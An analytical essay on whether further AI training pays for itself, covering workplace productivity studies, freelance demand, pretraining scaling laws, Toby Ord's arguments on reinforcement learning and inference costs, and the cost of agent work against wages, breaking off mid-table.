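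The closest thing to a trial in a real job is Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability. One research institute doesn't represent the whole economy, but its work is done almost entirely on computers, which should suit AI.

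### What people produce with AI

Field studies of people using AI in their own jobs provide the most evidence about programmers. He et al. (July 2026) followed 802 developers, whose pull requests (batches of changes proposed for a shared body of code) reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

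There is even less sign of AI's effect in company profits. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. This is weak evidence about productivity, since managers may not know how much AI contributed and competition can force companies to pass the savings on to customers. It is better evidence about how easily companies could justify paying much more for AI.

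Freelance work has changed faster. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer listings in 11 of 12 categories, with writing down 32 per cent and translation down 20 per cent. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market.

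Some of the demand has shifted to other kinds of work. Huxiu reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 per cent in a year, although the average contract paid 13 per cent less. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI with Upwork published in November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. OpenAI and Upwork both have an obvious interest in that finding.

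AI isn't necessarily the cause of a fall in listings. In the Netherlands the number of self-employed people fell by 62,000 in a year, and Welingelichte Kringen attributes most of that to stricter checks on companies that disguise employees as contractors. On Upwork, though, small and simple jobs have declined most, as one would expect if clients now do them with a chatbot.

### How a large gain shrinks

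Writing code is only part of releasing software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review and test the changes, and repair whatever breaks. Under Amdahl's law, this other work could be enough to explain the figures of Demirer and colleagues. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, which is what a 180 per cent rise in activity means if activity is a fair measure of speed, and leaves everything else unchanged. Releases would then rise by 30 per cent if coding was originally about 36 per cent of the work. That share is quite believable, so no further explanation is needed. With the same share, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent.

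Activity is probably not a fair measure of speed. When code takes less effort to write, developers write more of it, including changes that nobody would have bothered with before. Colleagues then have to spend time reviewing each additional pull request. If pull requests double, some of the apparent gain in output is therefore extra work for reviewers.

The additional output may also be worth less. Most developers start with what they think people want most, so AI helps them get to their less promising ideas. This is consistent with downloads not keeping up with releases. Companies face the same problem if employees spend the hours they save on low-priority tasks.

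Kording and Marinescu reported a similar gap between single tasks and whole workforces for earlier chatbots, and the gap remains even though models are now far better. Barton notes that AI seems to have added little, if anything, to measured US productivity growth while models' test scores rose sharply.

### Slow adoption or missing ability

One explanation is that AI can already do much more than companies ask of it, but they need years to reorganise work, give it access to their files and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. If so, output would keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving today. The accounting result supports this explanation, because accountancy firms have not replaced junior staff nearly as fast as perfect scores would suggest. So does the sharp fall in demand for freelancers on Upwork, where a client can stop hiring a translator without reorganising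 anything.

The other explanation is that models still lack abilities that most jobs require, and that companies are right not to rely on them. The best evidence for this comes from tests in which SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI gave the work directly to models. The models still fell short, and slow adoption can't explain that. They seem to lack judgement about what somebody wants more than they lack knowledge. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user asked for. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a more admiring post on the blog One Useful Thing, calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that in most jobs, using a computer is just one task among many.

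Slow adoption probably explains more of the gap than lack of ability does for short, well-specified tasks, but less of it for whole jobs. Replacing a worker, or multiplying output tenfold, requires AI to do nearly the whole job, so lack of ability is the more important obstacle here. That obstacle may not last, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8 to 41.3 per cent in about four months. Field studies cannot keep up with that pace, because one published in September describes tools from some months earlier.

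If slow adoption is the main obstacle to AI doing more of people's work, AI revenue can keep growing without larger training runs, and investors may reasonably wait for that revenue before paying for the next run. Waiting won't help if the main obstacle is the systems' ability, because somebody will have to finance more training or find better algorithms.

### Where present systems stand

Whether AI can pay for its own further training depends more on company revenue than on the results of these tests. The field evidence is mixed, since usage is growing quickly but most companies in McKinsey's survey can't identify any effect on their earnings.

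Present systems are far from raising output per worker tenfold. Among programmers, whose work suits AI unusually well, the measured gains are 2.09-fold for pull requests and 1.3-fold for releases. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and perhaps as much as threefold. For freelance projects, Fable 5.2's success rate would raise output about 1.5-fold if checking took 10 per cent of the freelancer's time. With the same checking time, the 12 per cent success rate on GDPx would save only about 2 per cent of the time.

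Replacing a remote worker is also out of reach for now. Fable 5.2 still falls short on 58.7 per cent of the freelance projects, which are single jobs that come with the necessary files and require no conversation with the client. The price of computation is no longer the main obstacle. The best model on GDPx cost about $51 per attempt, roughly what the professionals in GDPval's cost estimates earn in an hour. But only 12 per cent of attempts succeed, so each success costs about $430, and the employer still needs somebody to identify the successful attempts. AI has overtaken the junior accountant on well-defined tasks, but outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in nearly every occupation is even further away than replacing a remote worker.

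## Estimating what more pretraining buys

Present systems fall well short of both thresholds, so we need to estimate how much closer a larger training run would bring them. Researchers have measured how a model's error in predicting text falls with more pretraining, and they can write the relation as a formula. Estimating what a given fall in that error is worth to an employer is much harder.

### The scaling law

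Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. To measure it, they give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it gives to each next token in the text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so it falls as the predictions improve. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent.

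Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = *L*∗ + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *L*∗ is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It isn't zero, because no reader can know exactly how a sentence will continue. *a*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *b*/*D*^β is the extra loss from limited text. The constants *a* and *b* set the size of these two losses, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fitted values were 1.69 for *L*∗, 406.4 for *a*, 410.7 for *b*, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

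Training compute is about 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

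### What it costs to halve the error

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier, simpler formula with no floor, in which the loss is proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is training compute. Under this formula, halving the loss requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, which is about a million.

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a very different answer for the loss above the floor. Halving that loss requires halving both error terms, which takes about 7.7 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.34)) and about 11.9 times as much text (2^(1/0.28)). Multiplying the two gives about 90 times the compute.

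The answers differ mainly because the million-fold figure is for halving the whole loss, including the part that no amount of training can remove. The Chinchilla formula gives a model like Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is irremovable, so no increase in compute could halve the total. Halving only the removable part takes a 90-fold increase in compute and lowers the loss to about 1.81, a fall of 6 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues' formula would predict a 20 per cent fall for the same increase, so it is the more optimistic of the two at this scale.

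The two teams also disagreed about how to divide the compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase to train a larger model, because larger models learn more from each token, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. But they used the same training schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well shorter runs could do, and many of their models were very small.

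They expected their formula to break down by about 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, at a loss of about 1.7. They suggested that the distance above the floor would then be a more meaningful measure. The largest training runs have since passed 10²⁶ operations, so the million-fold figure is of little use for judging today's models.

The 90-fold figure is also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published chart and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values imply about 49 times the compute. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to a different collection of text, and its values imply about 51 times.

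| Fit | Floor | Exponents | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor | Share of that loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 (on compute) | 1,000,000 times | 11% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 and 0.28 | 91 times | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 and 0.366 | 49 times | 34% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.353 and 0.353 | 51 times | 33% |

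All of these fits come from models far smaller than today's. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula with a floor describes the original results well but predicts the loss of larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. The formula is a reasonable guide to what the next tenfold increase in compute will do, but a poor one for a thousandfold increase.

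### How poor the returns are

The philosopher Toby Ord took the million-fold figure as evidence that compute gives extremely poor returns. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute needed rises with the 20th power of accuracy. He noted that computer scientists seldom meet powers above three, and would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needed rose with the 20th. Ord thought the Chinchilla results looked even worse, because their curve bends away from a power law as compute grows. In his view, better algorithms don't change this, because even if they cut the compute for every step to a third, each step would still need the same multiple of the compute used for the one before.

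Part of this argument fails. The Chinchilla curve bends because the loss includes the floor. Subtracting the floor leaves a power law, in which the compute needed rises with roughly the sixth power of accuracy rather than the 20th. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Ord said that it takes a million times the compute to halve the "error that's remaining". According to the fits with a floor, halving the error that training can still remove takes 50 to 90 times the compute, so he overstated the compute needed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

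A weaker form of his conclusion holds, since a sixth power is still steep. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining removable error. If the corrected formula held that far, paying for a thousand times as much computation, 10²⁹ operations instead of 10²⁶, would lower the loss by only about 2 per cent, from about 1.88 to 1.84.

Ord accepted that financial returns might grow much faster than the technical measures, possibly even faster than costs, in which case each model could pay for the next. So we can't tell from the scaling law whether more training is worth buying, because that depends on how much a small fall in loss increases a model's usefulness. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* reads his essay as predicting that progress will soon stall unless AI speeds up research or somebody finds a new method, which is a stronger claim than Ord made.

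### Why a small fall in loss can matter

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with skill. Some are easy, such as the end of a common phrase, and others are close to random, such as a stranger's surname. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on working something out, like the total at the bottom of an invoice. A model that raises the probability it assigns to the right total from 10 to 90 per cent goes from useless to fairly dependable at invoices, but its average loss falls by 0.01 × ln 9, or about 0.02, which is half the fall in the thousandfold example.

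Chinchilla's loss on general web text was between 3 and 4 per cent lower than Gopher's, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, was more than seven points higher, at 67.5 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues had expected that small drops in loss could hide large gains in ability. They compared loss to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which inventions produced it.

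But if loss is a poor measure of ability, a reliable trend in loss doesn't guarantee a reliable trend in ability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in mid-2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that users care about what a model can do, not how well it predicts the next word, and that there is no law for forecasting which new abilities, if any, the next tenfold increase will bring. If models can only do tasks that resemble something in their training data, the gains will end once the data covers every such task.

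Both sides are right about the loss. Anyone who wants to know whether more compute pays has to measure useful work directly.

### Experiments with professionals

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has done this in two randomised experiments. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each worked unaided or with one of 13 language models trained with very different amounts of compute. The translators completed 1,800 short tasks in all, and earned a bonus when three experienced colleagues graded a translation highly.

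Translators took an average of 414 seconds per task with a model and 601 seconds without one. Among those who had a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute was associated with 12.3 per cent less time per task, grades 0.18 standard deviations higher and 16.1 per cent more earnings per minute. Slower translators benefited most, with their time falling by 21.1 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for faster ones. Larger models also tend to be newer, so these figures probably include some of the benefit of better algorithms.

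The follow-up, Merali's 2025 paper of the same title, covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks that took about 26 minutes, such as revising a report or analysing a test comparing two web pages, again alone or with one of 13 models. Access to a model raised their basic earnings per minute by 81 per cent. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8 per cent.

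Merali attributes 56 per cent of that yearly gain to compute and the rest to algorithms, but the split is uncertain because it rests on an estimate that ten times the compute cuts task time by about 6 per cent. That estimate has a p-value of about 0.31, so the data can't rule out that compute alone had no effect. The translation result is statistically much stronger, but it covers only one occupation, which suits language models unusually well.

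Even if these estimates are right, the gains are far less than tenfold. If they compound, a thousand times the compute would multiply output per hour by about 1.5 in translation and 1.2 in the other professions.

The second experiment also suggests why. Merali had experts grade the models' unaided work on the analytical tasks. The models' average grade rose by half a point on a seven-point scale with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6, while unaided people averaged 3.5. People working with a model averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, improving the weak models' drafts but making the strong models' drafts worse.

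So extra compute may be worth little to a company that has a person rework all the output, but a great deal to one that can use it unedited. This suggests that extra compute is worth more for replacing workers than for multiplying their labour, at least in short, self-contained writing and analysis. The experiment is weaker evidence about longer jobs, because its models were chatbots with limited access to tools and helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software.

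Merali also projects that AI will raise American productivity by about 20 per cent over the next decade. The projection assumes that the yearly gain of 8 per cent continues, but that gain comes from a period when training compute grew about sixfold a year. If compute stopped growing and only the algorithmic part of the gain continued, the same calculation would give about 13 per cent.

### The supply of text

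Pretraining needs text as well as compute, and the amount of text that makes the best use of compute grows with roughly its square root. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with one trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 292 trillion. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 1,000 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024.

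Without fresh text, pretraining runs into something like a technical wall. If a developer had only those 15 trillion tokens, the best model size under the corrected formula would be about 920 billion parameters, and the loss would be about 0.065 above the floor. Slightly more than half of that gap comes from the model's limited size and the rest from the limited text, so even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of it.

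Developers also use more text than the formula recommends, often training a smaller model for longer because it costs less to run. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 20 times as much training compute as the first Llama model of about that size.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think companies will run out of text completely. More is always available, but it gets increasingly expensive, especially now that copyright holders expect payment. New sources can also be smaller than they look. YouTube has about 150 billion minutes of video, but much of it has little usable speech, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that transcribing all of it would yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. The shortage of text is therefore partly a matter of cost, and it makes each further increase in training more expensive than the price of computation alone suggests.

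A developer can also train on the same text more than once. Chinchilla's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and its main collection of web pages about 1.25 times. But a model learns less from a page it has already seen, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for more than one pass through the data.

Another possible source is synthetic data, text that models write for other models to learn from. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor saw it as a way to fill particular gaps, such as mathematics or rare languages, rather than as a replacement for human text. They acknowledged the great success of AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go in 2016 and whose successors learned entirely by playing against themselves. Self-play works in Go because the rules decide who has won. They thought programming might allow something similar but expected such fields to be exceptions. Reinforcement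 learning has since made the most progress in fields like these, where a computer can check the answer.

### The wall of 2024 and what came after it

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to extending the trend at all, because a trend line contains no sign that it is about to flatten. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then stopped in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much for too little benefit. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s because airlines cared more about fuel. Language models might have a couple of tenfold increases left, they wrote, or might already be done. This is a good argument against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect a plateau at any particular time.

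Later that year, news outlets reported that the newest large models at OpenAI and its rivals were improving less than their developers had hoped, and many people concluded that scaling up pretraining was no longer producing large gains. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. It was the company's largest model so far and very expensive to use, and many users found it only slightly better than cheaper models.

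The best record of what happened next is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI gives each model a single score based on at least four tests from a pool of more than three dozen. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point has no fixed economic value. The index is useful because it can compare models from different years even after the best ones score near the maximum on the older tests.

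| Model | Released | Score | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | no |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | no |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | no |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | yes |

GPT-4.5 scored about 11 points higher than GPT-4, which came out two years earlier, and was the best model of its kind, but other methods delivered more for less money. OpenAI's o1, released ten weeks before GPT-4.5, scored 5 points higher than it because o1 was trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned at length before answering. Within two months of GPT-4.5's release, OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-4.1 had practically the same score.

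GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher on the index, even though Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

AI progress sped up, so people who took the reports to mean it was ending were wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, before the reports appeared, and estimates that the pace rose by 90 per cent. The narrower claim that pretraining alone had become a poor investment is much better supported. But even models without reasoning kept improving at a steady pace until GPT-4.5, so the index shows no sudden halt in their progress either.

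However, it may overstate the general speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, including the index and METR's time horizons, but all three are weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change of pace. AI may have improved more slowly at work that a computer can't easily check.

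The index also allows a rough estimate of how much extra pretraining compute improves a model when little else changes. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 together in July 2024, all trained on about the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. The smallest scored 115.4 and the largest, with about 50 times the compute, scored 129.0. That is about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, equivalent to seven months of progress at the recent pace. The gains shrank between the two largest models, where a sixfold increase in compute added only 3.5 points, although each score has a margin of error of several points.

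On these figures, a developer who could not afford the next tenfold increase in pretraining would fall behind by months rather than years if the other sources of progress continued. We can't tell from Llama 3.1 how much those sources depend on pretraining. If reinforcement learning works better on a model that has learned more from text, a larger pretraining run is worth more than 8 points.

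## Estimating what reasoning training and longer running time buy

When pretraining began to look like a poor investment in late 2024, developers could instead use more compute for reinforcement learning or let the finished model write more before it answered. OpenAI's o1 did both. The two work best together because reinforcement learning trains a model to work through problems at length.

Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet he took to be its starting point. In his posts about the result (2025), he attributed 82, 63 and 92 per cent of the gain on three tests to longer reasoning, and the rest to better answers of the same length.

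Using more compute for reasoning shifts costs from training, which all requests share, to each individual request. A training run that costs $1 billion adds ten cents to each request if customers make ten billion requests, and one cent if they make a hundred billion. A request that needs a dollar's worth of reasoning still costs a dollar, however many requests customers make. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1 per cent to the training cost of the first reasoning models, but that their best results took about 30 times as much inference compute.

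Developers can turn some of this running cost back into a training cost. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) points out that a lot depends on whether a company uses the extra inference to serve customers or to train its next model. In distillation, a large model writes out long solutions and a smaller one learns to imitate them. The developer pays for the long solutions once, and customers get a cheaper model.

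### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) starts from a two-panel chart that OpenAI published with o1. Both panels show scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other the compute the finished model uses. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell from the spacing that each covers about a hundredfold range on a logarithmic scale.

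Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Gaining 60 points through reinforcement learning would therefore take about 3.6 tenfold increases, or 4,300 times the compute. Ord rounds the second slope to half the first, so his estimate is four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 fits his estimate well, with a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold increases.

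Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Two earlier estimates, one of them from Epoch AI, imply that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, gives the same gain as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching that gain takes a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. This figure is much less certain than the 10,000, because it combines two rough conversion rates from different tests and models.

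A plausible reason for such poor returns is that reinforcement learning provides so little feedback. A model may generate thousands of tokens and receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it is corrected at every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first, because developers had spent so little on it. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by about 9 per cent. But a chart from xAI, the maker of Grok 4, suggested in July 2025 that the company was already using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, a tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each further one by nearly ten. Ord concluded that developers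 might get one more cheap tenfold increase.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The slopes come from a few points on a chart without numbers, and they describe early methods that OpenAI had little reason to make efficient. Epoch AI cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another, although with far less compute than o1 used. If the slope doubled, the same gain would take two tenfold increases in compute instead of four, or 100 times the compute instead of 10,000 times.

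Ord has good evidence that multiplying compute for early reinforcement learning improved performance less than multiplying inference compute by the same factor, but weak evidence about how large the difference is now. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about the same pace for ten months after GPT-5. That doesn't refute him, since he expected one more cheap increase and expected any clear slowdown to come in 2027 or later.

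Expensive reinforcement learning can save money by reducing inference, even if Ord is right that a tenfold increase helps only about as much as tripling the tokens a model uses. For a developer that has spent *R* on reinforcement learning and expects to spend *B* running the model over its lifetime, the tenfold increase costs another 9*R* and tripling the tokens costs another 2*B*. More training is therefore cheaper when *B* is more than 4.5 times *R*.

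If $1 billion has already been spent on reinforcement learning, the lifetime cost of running the model would have to exceed $4.5 billion for a tenfold increase and $45 billion for the next one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on all compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in late 2026. The first increase therefore looks affordable for the largest developers, but the second looks doubtful, especially if a successor replaces the model within months.

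### What longer running time buys

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), written for Forethought, Ord warns about charts like OpenAI's, which plot cost on a logarithmic axis. On that axis, diminishing returns appear as a straight line and look like steady progress.

Such a line doesn't show that the model is reasoning well. Another team had models attempt problems tens, hundreds or thousands of times and took the best answer. This brute-force method also produced nearly straight lines between about 20 and 80 per cent. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but he couldn't confirm it from the chart. A steeper line or a higher plateau would be better evidence of progress. In METR's tests on machine learning research, the line was steeper for people than for models, meaning that people made better use of extra hours.

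Ord's main example is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent and o1 scored 32 per cent, but the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test. Ord expected algorithms to get about three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.4 times, so costs would fall about fourfold a year and the thousandfold gap would take roughly five years to close.

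In April 2025 the organisation behind the test raised its cost estimate for the cheaper version of o3 from $20 to $200 a puzzle, and Ord (2025) presumed that the cost of the expensive version had risen from $3,000 to $30,000. Costs then fell far faster than he had expected. Ghauri's *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year* (2025), a short post about the ARC Prize leaderboard, reports that the cost of scoring about 75 per cent fell from $200 to $0.67 a puzzle within a year. That is cheaper than a person, but the score is lower than the 88 per cent in Ord's estimate. Developers were competing on this test, so ordinary work probably didn't get cheaper as quickly.

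Extra reasoning can also make a model more reliable, which matters more to an employer than a competition score. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a coding agent given the original description of one software fault fixed it 47 per cent of the time at low thinking effort and 99 per cent of the time at high effort. With better-organised instructions, it succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time overall. On that task, an employer could have got the same reliability by organising the instructions better.

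### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR's time horizons describe the best a model can do, whatever it costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord tries to add the cost from a METR chart that plots several models' time horizons against the money spent on each task. He divides the cost of an attempt by the time a skilled person would need, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a software engineer's $120 an hour.

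At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). But each model gets much more expensive as it approaches the limit of what it can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, or roughly $10 per attempt, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $240 per attempt. The two-hour tasks take a person 2.7 times as long but cost GPT-5 about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where half of its attempts failed, o3 cost $350 an hour.

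Models on the chart with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't keep growing. But he notes that the chart has few models and that METR kept some of them running long after they had stopped improving. He adds that METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, so their true costs may be several times lower.

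Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model using more compute on larger tasks is no more a sign of waste than a person spending more hours on them, and that such figures are commonly misread for this reason. This objection is sound for total cost per task but weaker for Ord's hourly rates, which already account for task length.

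Tests whose questions stay the same avoid the problem. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on three such tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models improved only about half as fast with the cost of the test held constant. On the AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, the best models improved only 14 and 12 per cent faster than the cost-adjusted trend. Higher spending on inference therefore explains much of the progress on science questions but little of the progress in mathematics or programming.

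*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that even a $100,000 query could be a good buy if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. But most paid work has a going rate, and an employer won't pay much more than that for a model to do it.

### Cheaper tokens and cheaper work

Ord's agent costs come from models that were the best available when they came out. Epoch AI's main objection is that these costs fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for about the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, which is roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster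 rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

The price per token alone is a poor guide to the cost of a task. According to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a million tokens from GPT-6 Sol cost $2 for new input, $10 for output and 20 cents for cached input, which is text the system has already processed. Coding agents mostly reread their own earlier work, and in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* output was less than 4 per cent of an agent's tokens but at least half of its bill. The choice of model affects the cost even more. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and about 5 cents with the open model GLM, though their answers may not be equally good.

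Gundlach and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a test. They then estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Test | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
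| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A value below 1 means the price rose, so the data don't rule out that the price failed to fall on SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to paid work. On GPQA, the price of reaching the most demanding range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the least demanding range.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured prices across the whole market rather than only those of the cheapest models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Individual models' prices fell by only 7 per cent a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more ability at about the same price. Two months account for half the decline, and the price index didn't fall between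 January and July 2026.

The first version of Zhu's paper also included a result for the price of a completed task. Zhu withdrew it in the November 2026 version because every per-task estimate was consistent with either a rise or a fall in price. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu's data can't test that figure either, since they include only 14 of the 87 models it is based on. The 13-fold fall is compatible with Zhu's 40 per cent fall, because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, while Zhu averages over everything on sale. Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to an employer who can switch freely to the cheapest adequate model.

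It may still be too optimistic for real jobs. Epoch AI itself warns that heavily distilled models tend to do better on tests than in other uses, and that very small models may never make good general agents. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI also expects a chip shortage to raise the price of the most capable models, particularly for long agent work, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

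### A two-hour task against the wage

Ord's figures for GPT-5 allow a direct comparison with a wage. A two-hour programming task costs $240 if an engineer does it at $120 an hour. An attempt by GPT-5 also costs $240, and half of the attempts fail. If an engineer takes 24 minutes to check each attempt, which is an assumption, checking adds $48. With *a* for the cost of an attempt, *c* for the cost of checking it and *p* for the success rate, the cost of each success is

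(*a* + *c*) / *p* = (240 + 48) / 0.5 = $576

This is 2.4 times the wage. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which isn't true of tasks that a model always fails. An employer could instead let the model try once and have the engineer do the task if it fails, which would cost $408 on average. Under both policies, AI is cheaper only if *a* + *c* is less than *p* times the wage.

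| What changes | Attempt | Checking | Success rate | Cost per success |
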